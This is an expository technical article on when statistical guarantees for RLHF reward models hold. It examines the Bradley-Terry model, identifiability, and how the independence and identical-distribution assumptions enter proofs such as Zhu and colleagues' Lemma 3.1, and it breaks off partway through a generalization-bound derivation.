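# Independent, identically distributed comparisons as the premise of reward-model guarantees

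## Comparisons, reward models and what a guarantee promises

A reward model is a function that scores a response to a prompt. Developers fit it to human judgments of which of two responses is better, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is practical because a person who could not write an ideal answer, or rate an answer numerically, can usually pick the better of two.

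Much of the method's theory concerns what the fitted scores approach as judgments accumulate. Most of the theorems treat the judgments as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same unchanging source and is unaffected by the others. Real datasets rarely fit this description, because a few raters label thousands of records, several records share a prompt, and collection can run for months while the models being compared change.

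### From one comparison to a reward

A comparison is a record of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a rater preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take one from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check a current source. The label records only that the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. It does not show how strongly, or whether the reason was accuracy, length or the caution at the end.

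Getting from such labels to scores takes an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bradley's own review, *Paired Comparisons*, mentions food technology, marketing research and sports competition as its main fields of use. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the model sets

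$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the logistic function $\sigma$ is the reward gap, measured in log-odds. A gap of 0 gives each answer an even chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. If the gap between the two answers about the president were 2, about twelve labels in a hundred would still favour "Jacob Zuma", and under the model those twelve would be noise.

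Fitting means choosing the reward function under which the observed labels are most probable. With $y_i^+$ for the preferred response in record $i$ and $y_i^-$ for the other, the log-likelihood of $n$ records is

$$\ell(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the reward function that makes this sum largest. A record that agrees with a fitted gap of 2 costs 0.13 in log-likelihood, while one that contradicts it costs 2.13, so the fit gives way mostly where labels contradict it.

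The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the labels' separate probabilities, and that product is the probability of the whole dataset only if the labels are independent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs, "no annotator effects", among the Bradley-Terry assumptions and adds that these are often violated in practice. Strictly, the Bradley-Terry formula covers a single label, and independence is assumed only when the probabilities are multiplied. A developer can maximize the same sum over dependent records and still get an estimate, but it is then doubtful what value the estimate converges to as records are added and how far it still is from that value.

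For language models, the reward function is usually a pretrained model with a small linear layer on top that turns the model's final internal state into one number, as Lambert (2026) describes in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be that internal state, a list of $d$ features (4,096 in LLaMA 7B), and let $\theta$ be the weights of the linear layer. Then $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, the reward gap is $\theta^\top[\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)]$, and fitting $\theta$ is a logistic regression on feature differences. Developers generally train the layers underneath as well, so the features change during the fit, but much of the theory holds them fixed.

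### Why comparisons reveal only differences

The likelihood depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so no number of labels can distinguish the two sets of scores. The shift can even vary by prompt, because raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt. A score of 3 for an answer about South Africa and a score of 1 for a poem therefore do not show that the answer is better than the poem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that one should judge a reward model by its accuracy and calibration on held-out pairs and by its downstream effects, and not read its raw score as an absolute utility.

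Theorists who want a single true parameter must choose it by convention. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, require the rewards of all possible responses to a prompt to sum to zero. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, require the same of the coordinates of $\theta$. The scale needs no such convention if the noise has the standard logistic form, because doubling every reward would turn a 73% preference into an 88% one, a difference that can be detected in the labels.

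A more serious gap in the data appears when the compared responses never differ in some feature. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The difference is $(0,1)$, so the labels provide information about the second weight and none about the first. Similarly, if no comparison pairs an answer that has a source with one that doesn't, the labels provide no evidence about whether raters value sources, however many labels there are.

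### Recovering the reward and predicting the next label

Two kinds of theorem go under the name of a guarantee for reward models, and they promise different things.

Consistency is a promise about parameters: the estimate converges to the true $\theta^*$ as comparisons accumulate. Zhu and colleagues prove a version with a rate. They draw each prompt from a fixed distribution, draw the responses from a fixed distribution given the prompt, and let the Bradley-Terry probability decide the label. Provided that the data cover every direction in which $\theta$ can vary, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

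$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ gets smaller as the possible rewards spread out, since near-unanimous comparisons provide little information. The norm on the left is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gaps over the pairs that raters saw, because $\Sigma$ is the average of the outer products of the feature differences in the data. Halving that error takes four times as many comparisons.

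A generalization bound promises something about future labels instead. Let $L(r)$ be the average log-likelihood that a reward function $r$ would earn on fresh comparisons from the same source, and $\hat L(r)$ the average it earns on the $n$ records in hand. Luo and colleagues, who work with neural networks, split the shortfall of the fitted $\hat r$ in two:

$$L(r^*)-L(\hat r)\;\le\;2\sup_{r}\,|L(r)-\hat L(r)|\;+\;\inf_{r}\,[L(r^*)-L(r)].$$

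Both the supremum and the infimum run over the networks that the fit can choose from. The first term is the largest mismatch between training performance and true performance for any network in that class. It shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, times a factor that grows with the size of the network. The second term is the distance between the true reward and the best network available, and more data does not reduce it. Letting the class grow with the data removes this term but makes the bound shrink more slowly. The leading term of the paper's final bound falls as $n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$, where $d$ is now the number of inputs to the reward and $\beta$ is its smoothness. With twenty inputs and $\beta=2$, the exponent is one twelfth, so halving that term takes 4,096 times as much data.

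A generalization bound can hold even when the data are not enough to recover the reward function's weights. Suppose that in every comparison the longer response also has more citations, in exact proportion to its extra length. We cannot tell from these labels whether raters like length or citations. A fit that credits either will predict new labels from the same source equally well, so the bound holds. The missing information matters once a language model learns to write long answers with no citations, because their score depends on how the fit divides credit between length and citations. Weights that the data do determine remain right for prompts from elsewhere, as long as the same reward function applies there.

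A small average error on the compared pairs also does not guarantee good behaviour from a model trained on the scores. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which always picking the top-scoring response loses, in expectation, at least 0.1 of reward at every sample size above one. The loss comes from responses that the data barely cover, so they propose a pessimistic estimate that lowers the scores of such responses.

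### What i.i.d. means, and what is weaker

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask what a Bradley-Terry fit recovers when real preferences may not follow the model, but they still assume i.i.d. records. The term "i.i.d." combines two properties, independence and identical distribution, and is easy to confuse with three related ones.

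| Property | Meaning | Example in preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Knowing some records does not change the probabilities for the others | Each label comes from a different, randomly drawn rater who works alone on a fresh prompt |
| Identically distributed | Every record has the same distribution | Prompts, responses and raters arrive in the same mix in March as in October |
| Conditionally independent | Records are independent once one knows some further fact | One rater's labels help to predict that rater's next label, but add nothing for someone who already knows the rater's tastes |
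| Stationary | A run of consecutive records has the same joint distribution wherever it starts | Each verdict colours the rater's next one, equally strongly in every week |
| Exchangeable | The joint distribution stays the same when the records change order | One panel, chosen at random, labels the whole dataset |

Identical distribution alone guarantees little. A file that repeats one record a hundred times has identically distributed entries but only the information of a single comparison. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) shows that i.i.d. records are always exchangeable and exchangeable records are always identically distributed, but exchangeable records can depend on one another through something they share. Stationarity is weaker than exchangeability. The rater whose verdicts carry over from one comparison to the next produces a stationary sequence,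 but not an exchangeable one, because shuffling it would separate neighbours that resemble each other.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d., though the two are easy to confuse because the order of the file is irrelevant under both. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. It behaves as if someone first drew a distribution at random and then drew every record independently from that distribution. Bruno de Finetti proved this for two-valued records in 1931 and for real-valued ones in 1937. *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) describes the two-valued case as repeated flips of a coin whose weight is itself drawn at random. The observed frequency of heads converges to the weight of the coin that was drawn, rather than to the average weight of all the coins that might have been.

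A finite exchangeable sequence need not be a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. Suppose a rater must choose the first-listed response in exactly one of two comparisons, and is equally likely to do so in either. The two labels are exchangeable but never agree, whereas under any mixture of i.i.d. sequences they would agree at least half the time.

### Two panels and a coin

A small example shows what the theorem means for preference data. A developer wants to know whether people prefer the shorter of two answers. A fair coin flip determines which of two panels labels all the comparisons. Raters on one panel favour the shorter answer with probability 0.8, and raters on the other with probability 0.2. Given the choice of panel, the labels are independent.

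Write 1 for a label that favours the shorter answer and 0 otherwise. Before the coin lands, every label has mean 0.5. A particular sequence of $n$ labels with $k$ ones has probability

$$\tfrac12\,(0.8)^k(0.2)^{n-k}+\tfrac12\,(0.2)^k(0.8)^{n-k},$$

which depends on how many ones there are and not on where they stand, so the labels are exchangeable. They are far from independent. Two of them agree with probability 0.68, where independent labels with the same mean would agree half the time.

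The average of the labels has variance $0.09+0.16/n$. The first term comes from the developer's single coin flip, so collecting more labels doesn't reduce it. The second comes from the raters' individual noise and vanishes as the number of labels $n$ grows. The average therefore converges to either 0.8 or 0.2. The fitted Bradley-Terry reward gap converges to $+1.39$ or $-1.39$, whereas a 50% preference across the two panels would correspond to a gap of zero.

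Nothing in the file shows this. After 10,000 labels from the first panel, the usual i.i.d. formula estimates the share who favour shorter answers at 0.80 ± 0.008. The interval is sound for that panel, but the estimate is off by 0.3 for the two panels combined. More labels from the first panel would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### Four conditions inside the premise

When theorems about reward models assume i.i.d. comparisons, they assume several conditions that can fail separately. Four matter most, and different steps of the proofs rely on different ones.

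1. Correct centring: each label's expected value, given its query and everything before it, is what one fixed reward function predicts.
2. Independent label noise: given the design, which is the set of prompts and response pairs put to raters, one label's deviation from its expected value says nothing about another's.
3. A design that does not depend on the labels: nobody chooses a prompt or a pair of responses in light of labels that have already come in.
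4. A target distribution that matches the sampled one: the prompts, responses, raters and dates on which the developer wants the reward model to be right follow the same distribution as those in the data.

I.i.d. sampling alone ensures only the second and third conditions. Correct centring also requires the Bradley-Terry model, or something like it, to describe the raters correctly. No property of the dataset can ensure the fourth condition, because it concerns future use.

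Which condition the two panels violate depends on whose reward the developer wanted to learn. If it was the reward of the panel picked by the coin, the labels are centred correctly and their noise is independent, and problems arise only when the model serves people like those on the other panel. If it was the 50% preference across both panels, centring fails at the second label, because after a first label for the shorter answer, the expected value of the second is 0.68, not 0.5.

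## Where the maximum-likelihood proof uses independence

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the fitted weights in Lemma 3.1 of their paper. Only two lines of the roughly page-long proof depend on the distribution of the labels. One requires the noise in each label to have a mean of zero, and the other requires the noise in different labels to be independent. Dependent noise makes the estimate less precise for a given number of comparisons, and noise with a nonzero mean can make it converge to the wrong weights.

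### What the lemma bounds

The reward is the linear function introduced earlier, $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, with fixed features. For record $i$, let $\psi_i$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let $w_i$ be 1 if the rater preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. Feature vectors have length at most $L$ and admissible weight vectors have length at most $B$, so the reward gap between two responses is at most $2LB$ in absolute value.

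The data covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi_i\psi_i^\top .$$

For the error $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$, the norm $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ is again the root-mean-square error of the fitted gaps over the compared pairs. The full lemma holds for any $\lambda>0$: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

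The number $\lambda$ is needed only when the design misses some direction in which $\theta$ can vary. In that case, Zhu and colleagues suggest shrinking $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/n$, which keeps the same rate. The derivation below takes $\lambda=0$ for simplicity.

### The steps that hold for any labels

Let $f(\theta)$ be the average negative log-likelihood, the loss that the fit minimizes. Its matrix of second derivatives is

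$$\nabla^2f(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{2+e^{\theta^\top\psi_i}+e^{-\theta^\top\psi_i}}\;\psi_i\psi_i^\top .$$

No label appears in this formula. The fraction is largest, at 1/4, when the two responses have equal rewards, and it falls as the gap grows. Since gaps stay within $2LB$, it is never below

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}},$$

so the loss curves upward at least as fast as $\gamma\Sigma$ in every direction. This property is called strong convexity. For $LB=1$, the constant is $1/(2+7.389+0.135)\approx0.105$.

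The lemma's statement gives $\gamma$ with $LB$, which would make it 0.197, but the proof has $2LB$. The proof's version is correct, because a gap is the difference between two rewards that can each reach $LB$ in size. The slip does not change the rate in $n$, but no universal constant can absorb it. At $LB=5$ the two values of $\gamma$ differ by a factor of 146, and the numbers of comparisons they imply for a given accuracy differ by about 21,000 times.

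The next step uses only the definition of the estimate. Since $\hat\theta$ minimizes the loss, $f(\hat\theta)\le f(\theta^*)$. Together with the curvature, this gives

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2\;\le\;-\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top\Delta\;\le\;\|\nabla f(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma ,$$

and therefore $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma\le(2/\gamma)\,\|\nabla f(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. (The paper omits the factor of 2, which affects only the constant $C$.) So far nothing is random. The inequality would hold even if one person had filled in every label by copying the first. What remains is to show that the gradient of the loss at the true weights is small, and for that the proof needs assumptions about the labels.

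### The two lines about noise

Let $V_i=w_i-\sigma(\theta^{*\top}\psi_i)$ be the deviation of label $i$ from its predicted probability. If the true gap gives the first response a 73% chance, $V_i$ is 0.27 when the rater picks that response and −0.73 when the rater picks the other. Let $\Psi$ be the design matrix, whose rows are the $\psi_i$. Then

$$\nabla f(\theta^*)=-\frac1n\Psi^\top V,\qquad \|\nabla f(\theta^*)\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}=V^\top MV,\qquad M=\frac1{n^2}\Psi\Sigma^{-1}\Psi^\top .$$

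The matrix $M$ depends on the design alone. Its trace is at most $d/n$ and its largest eigenvalue at most $1/n$.

Zhu and colleagues state the independence assumption when they introduce $V$ as a random vector "with independent components". The next line gives its mean, $\mathbb E[V]=0$, and the bound $|V_i|\le1$.

To bound $V^\top MV$, they cite an inequality from Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*. It applies to a mean-zero vector $V$ if, for some $\tau$ and for every vector $\alpha$,

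$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\alpha^\top V}\big]\le e^{\tau^2\|\alpha\|^2/2}.$$

This is a condition on all the labels jointly. A bound on each $V_i$ separately does not establish it, but independence does, because the expectation then factors into one term per label and a standard inequality for bounded variables handles each term. With $\tau=1$, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$V^\top MV\;\le\;\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}+2\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

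The right-hand side is at most a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$. Taking the square root and multiplying by $2/\gamma$ yields the lemma.

The guarantee is loose in practice. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, $LB=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\tau=1/2$ (the best value for noise of this kind), the argument requires about 39 million comparisons to ensure a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in the reward gaps. The usual large-sample approximation gives about 1.6 million if most of the compared responses are close in reward. The rate $\sqrt{d/n}$ is therefore more informative than the constant.

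### Inflated variance and lasting bias

The expected value of the quadratic form shows what each of the two lines contributes:

$$\mathbb E[V^\top MV]=\sum_iM_{ii}\,\mathbb E[V_i^2]+\sum_{i\ne j}M_{ij}\,\mathbb E[V_iV_j].$$

The first sum is at most $d/(4n)$, even if the noise terms are dependent. Every term of the second sum is zero if the noise terms are independent with mean zero.

Suppose the means are still zero but the labels come in blocks of $m$, where labels in the same block can depend on each other in any way and different blocks are independent. The joint condition of Hsu and colleagues then still holds, with $\tau^2$ at most $m$ times as large. The bound on the squared error grows by the same factor, as though there were only $n/m$ comparisons. For a fixed block size, the error still goes to zero at rate $1/\sqrt n$.

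A nonzero mean has a different effect. Write $\mu_i=\mathbb E[V_i]$. The general theorem of Hsu and colleagues then has an extra term, proportional to

$$\mu^\top M\mu=\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mu_i\psi_i\Big\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}} .$$

This is the size of an average, so adding records does not shrink it unless the deviations $\mu_i$ cancel across the design. They might cancel if half the raters exaggerate a preference and the other half understate it, but not if most raters deviate in the same direction.

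An upper bound on the error can stay above zero even when the error itself goes to zero. A single pair of responses with a true reward gap of 1 is enough to show whether the error does stay above zero. The table gives the approximate root-mean-square error of the estimated gap for this pair. "Copied verdicts" means that each rater fills a block of 25 records with one verdict, and "reversed labels" means that the software reverses one label in ten at random.

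| Labels | 10,000 records | 1,000,000 records | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and correctly centred | 0.023 | 0.0023 | 0 |
| Copied verdicts | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Reversed labels | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Copying multiplies the error by five, the square root of 25, and collecting 25 times as many records offsets this. Reversal leaves the labels independent but lowers the share that favor the better response from 73.1% to 68.5%, so the estimated gap converges to 0.78 instead of 1.

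Dependence is harmless in the limit only if the blocks stay small relative to the dataset. In the earlier example of two panels and a coin, the whole dataset is one block, so $m=n$ and the bound does not shrink as the dataset grows. The resulting error is variance if we average over the coin flip, but bias if we condition on which panel was chosen.

The line $\mathbb E[V]=0$ is also weaker than correct centring, which fixes each label's expected value given everything before it. A label has only two possible values, so its expected value determines its distribution. If the developer chooses all the queries in advance and every label is correctly centred, earlier labels don't change the odds of later ones, so the labels are independent. The raters who copy their own verdicts violate correct centring at the second record of each block, even though each of their labels has the right mean on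 average. Hsu and colleagues also derive a somewhat looser inequality that assumes centring given the past instead of independence. Bounds for adaptive designs use inequalities of this type.

### What the proof requires of raters, dates and prompts

The definition of $V_i$ uses the same $\theta^*$ for every rater and date. If rater $j$ chooses by different weights $\theta_j$, the noise in that rater's labels has mean $\sigma(\theta_j^\top\psi_i)-\sigma(\theta^{*\top}\psi_i)$, which is generally not zero. The same is true of labels from a month when tastes differed. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) leaves rater effects out of most of its survey because much of the statistical theory for them remains open.

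Prompts, by contrast, need not be i.i.d. for this lemma. Zhu and colleagues describe prompts as draws from a fixed distribution, but they state the lemma conditionally on the queried prompts and responses, and the proof does not use how these were chosen. A developer could write every prompt by hand, or spread 10,000 comparisons over fifty prompts, and the bound would still hold for the resulting $\Sigma$ if the label noise were independent. Independence is a strong assumption when many labels concern one prompt, and it fails when a developer splits a ranking of several responses into pairs, a case for which the paper gives a separate proof.

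However, the developer must choose the queries without seeing the labels. Suppose a developer keeps showing the same pair to new raters until one of them prefers the shorter answer. Anyone who sees that the pair appears three times in the design can infer that the first two raters preferred the longer answer and the third preferred the shorter one. Given the design, the labels are fixed, so the noise does not have mean zero or vary independently. This happens even if every rater answers independently and according to the same reward.

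Fang and colleagues remark that independence of the outcomes given the comparison graph implicitly makes the choice of pairs independent of the items' strengths. Lemma 3.1 requires slightly less. If a developer uses outside knowledge to pair responses of similar quality, the choice of pairs depends on the rewards, but each label still has its Bradley-Terry probability and the proof still holds.

### Directions that the design does not cover

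The norm $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ weights each direction by how much the comparisons cover it. An error in a direction that no comparison covers adds nothing to the norm, and the norm can be small even when the error in a thinly covered direction is large.

No estimator can make up for such a gap in the data. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) studies the same linear setting with finitely many prompts and responses. It proves that if, for some prompt, the feature difference between two responses lies outside the span of the differences that raters compared, then there is a second weight vector such that every algorithm keeps a positive loss under at least one of the two vectors, however large $n$ is. The second vector can be chosen to differ from the first only in a direction that the comparisons don't cover, so both imply the same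 distribution of labels.

In Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem, thin coverage can lead to a poor estimate of one weight. The problem has one prompt and true weights $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. Raters compare responses 1 and 2 in $n-1$ records, and responses 2 and 3 in a single record. Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the data determine the second weight well, but only one label provides information about the first weight. Response 3 is truly better than response 2 by a gap of 1, but the rater prefers response 2 with probability 0.27. If that happens, the likelihood keeps rising as the first weight grows, and the fit stops only at the limit $B=2$ on the length of $\theta$.

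| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if the single label favours response 2 ($n$ large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, then gives response 1 and loses 1.0 relative to response 4. Because the choice depends on that one label, the expected loss in large samples is close to 0.27, well above the theorem's lower bound of 0.1.

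This is consistent with the lemma. The first weight is off by 2.36, but $\Sigma$ weights that direction by $1/n$, so the error adds only about $5.6/n$ to the mean squared error.

The example depends on the single record remaining the only one of its kind as $n$ grows. Although the theorem mentions a sampling distribution, the proof sets the counts directly. If responses 2 and 3 had received a fixed share of the comparisons, even one in a thousand, the estimate would converge and the loss would vanish. Chen and Tan hold the shares fixed and give an algorithm whose expected loss falls exponentially in $n$, provided that the comparisons span the differences that matter. The example therefore shows a problem with responses that remain rare in the data, not with i.i.d. sampling that has steady coverage.

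### Where the prompt distribution enters

Lemma 3.1 concerns the pairs in the data. A developer also wants to know how well a policy trained on the scores will do on prompts from some distribution $\rho$. Theorem 3.2 answers this for a pessimistic policy. Instead of the fitted reward, that policy maximizes the lowest average reward consistent with the error bound. Its loss relative to the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most the bound of Lemma 3.1, up to a constant, times

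$$\Big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\big[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))-v\big]\Big\| .$$

Here $v$ is a reference vector that the developer may choose. The factor is small if the best responses, averaged over $\rho$, have features in directions that the comparisons cover well. In the four-response example, the best response has features $(0,1,0)$, a direction that almost every record covers, so the loss of the pessimistic policy falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

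The training prompts need not come from $\rho$ here either. If raters compared mostly programming answers and users ask mostly medical questions, the theorem still applies as long as the same $\theta^*$ governs both kinds of prompt, but the factor may be enormous. The algorithm also takes $\rho$ as an input, so the developer must know which prompts users will send.

Instead of using a purely greedy policy, developers of language models usually add a penalty for departing from a reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that with this penalty the unadjusted estimate is enough. It comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best penalized objective with on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons, provided that the data cover the best policy. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate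 for the best policy gives each response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under the reference model, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Data that cover one candidate therefore cover the others to some extent. The result does not help in the four-response example, because the best penalized policy would still give responses 1 and 2 some probability, and a single record does not cover the weight they share.

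### The classical results for a fixed list of items

Statisticians worked out much of this theory for a fixed list of items, such as chess players or brands of coffee, where each item has its own strength and shares no features with the others. This is a special case of the linear model, with one indicator feature per item. The matrix $\Sigma$ is then the Laplacian of the comparison graph, in which the items are points and a line joins any two that raters have compared. If the graph has separate pieces, the labels provide no information about the relative strength of items in different pieces.

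Even a connected graph does not ensure a finite estimate. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits Ford (1957) with the exact condition under which all fitted probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. However the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using a directed graph with an arrow from each winner to the loser. An item that wins all its comparisons has no finite maximum-likelihood strength, and in the four-response example only the limit $B$ kept the estimate finite.

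Ford's condition concerns only the observed labels and involves no probability, but how likely it is to hold depends on whether those labels are independent. Suppose an item has an 88% chance of winning each of its ten comparisons. If the labels are independent, it wins all ten with probability 0.28, and this probability falls quickly as comparisons are added. If every label copies a single verdict, the item wins all its comparisons or loses them all, so the condition fails and no finite estimate exists at any sample size.

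Consistency results for long lists build on this condition. Simons and Yao proved in 1999 that if every item is compared with every other, the largest error over all items goes to zero as the list grows. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) summarizes their requirements as enough comparisons and a small enough range of strengths. It also extends the existence result to arbitrary graphs, with a condition on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which is the curvature matrix from the proof above up to scaling. According to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026), consistency also holds for sparse random graphs if each of $N$ items is compared with about $(\log N)^3$ others on average, or about 780 in a list of 10,000. The same paper describes more general designs as still challenging. All these results assume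 that the outcomes are independent given the graph and that the strengths are constant.

The closest precursor to Lemma 3.1 is Theorem 1 of *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). It assumes that the comparison graph is connected and fixed in advance, and that labels are drawn independently from constant strengths. The mean squared error of the maximum-likelihood estimate over the compared pairs is then of order $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of items. The paper also proves that no estimator can improve on that order.

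For the strengths themselves, the upper bound is of order $d/(\lambda_2n)$, where $\lambda_2$ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Laplacian, and it can depend heavily on which pairs are compared. With 100 responses, $\lambda_2$ is about 0.02 if raters compare all pairs equally often, but about 0.00001 if they compare each response only with its neighbours in a chain. The chain therefore needs about 2,000 times as many comparisons to reach the same upper bound. The average error over the compared pairs does not reflect this difference, because small errors between neighbours in a chain add up to large errors between its ends.

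Most responses appear in only a few records, so a reward model cannot rely on repeated comparisons of the same items. The features replace the comparison graph as the link between responses, and information about one response applies to others only as far as the linear form is correct.

### Rewards that are not linear

In practice developers train the whole network, so the reward is not linear in its parameters. In Appendix A, Zhu and colleagues show that the true parameters still minimize the expected loss, but their error bound for this case has an extra term that depends on the second derivatives of the reward and does not shrink with $n$. They leave open how to obtain an error that vanishes.

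The difficulty arises in the curvature step, which needed no labels when rewards were linear. For nonlinear rewards, the second derivative of the loss contains an extra sum, in which each label's noise multiplies the second derivative of its reward gap. Zhu and colleagues bound this sum by its worst case. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that it averages out because the noise has mean zero. Assuming i.i.d. samples, they obtain an error that goes to zero as $n$ grows. Their proof therefore uses the zero mean to control the curvature as well as the gradient, while the linear proof uses it only for the gradient.

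Their theorem answers the open question under conditions that large reward models do not meet. It requires the covariance matrix of the gradients of the reward gaps to have a positive smallest eigenvalue. With $n$ comparisons that matrix has rank at most $n$, so a network with seven billion trainable weights would need at least seven billion comparisons. A constant added to every score also violates the condition, because it cancels from every gap. In their simulated test, Chen and colleagues use a reward network with 84 parameters and no such constant in its output layer. The theorem also limits the length of $\theta$, and the limit tightens as the number of parameters and the nonlinearity grow.

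One can avoid these conditions by bounding the error in the predicted preferences rather than in the parameters, as the deep-network theory of Luo and colleagues also does. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) includes a short proof of a mostly classical result of this type. Suppose the fit chooses from $N$ candidate functions, including the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities is at most $4\ln(N/\delta)/n$, whether or not the reward is linear. This mean is taken over new prompts and responses from the sampling distribution, so the result, unlike Lemma 3.1, requires the prompts in the data to be drawn from that distribution.

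## Where generalization bounds use identical distribution

Lemma 3.1 bounds the error on pairs that raters have already seen, and its proof assumes almost nothing about how the developer chose the prompts. A generalization bound concerns comparisons that nobody has collected yet, so it needs an assumption that links them to past ones, usually that both have the same distribution.

### From one reward function to a whole class

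Let $Z_i$ be record $i$, with its prompt, two responses and label, and let the loss $\ell_r(Z_i)$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward function $r$ gives to the label. The population risk $R(r)$ is the expected loss on a fresh record from the target distribution, and the empirical risk $\hat R(r)$ is the average loss on the data. In the notation of the first section, $R(r) = -L(r)$ and $\hat R(r) = -\hat L(r)$. Each loss involves two responses but only one record, so the empirical risk is an ordinary average.

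Suppose first that someone wrote down $r$ before seeing any data. The expected value of $\hat R(r)$ equals $R(r)$ because every record has the target distribution. The average stays close to its expected value because the records are independent. If reward gaps are at most $G$ in size, the loss varies over an interval of length $G$, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded variables, gives

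$$P\big(|\hat R(r)-\mathbb E\hat R(r)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/G^2}.$$

With $G=2$ and 10,000 comparisons, the deviation is at most 0.027 with 95% probability. This inequality does not require the comparisons to have the same distribution.

The fitted $\hat r$ is a different case because the developer chose it for its low loss on these same records. A large network could memorize every label and reach an empirical risk near zero while predicting new labels no better than chance. Uniform convergence addresses this by bounding the difference between empirical and expected risk for all functions in the class at once. For a class of $N$ functions, one adds up the $N$ probabilities of a large deviation, which requires no further assumption about the data. For an infinite class, the classical proof compares the data with a second, imaginary dataset.

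### The ghost sample

Let $Z_1',\dots,Z_n'$ be a ghost sample, in which $Z_i'$ is an independent draw from the distribution of $Z_i$. Nobody collects these records, which exist only for the proof. Let $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Then

$$\mathbb E\sup_r\big[R(r)-\hat R(r)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\sup_r\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell_r(Z_i')-\ell_r(Z_i)\big]$$

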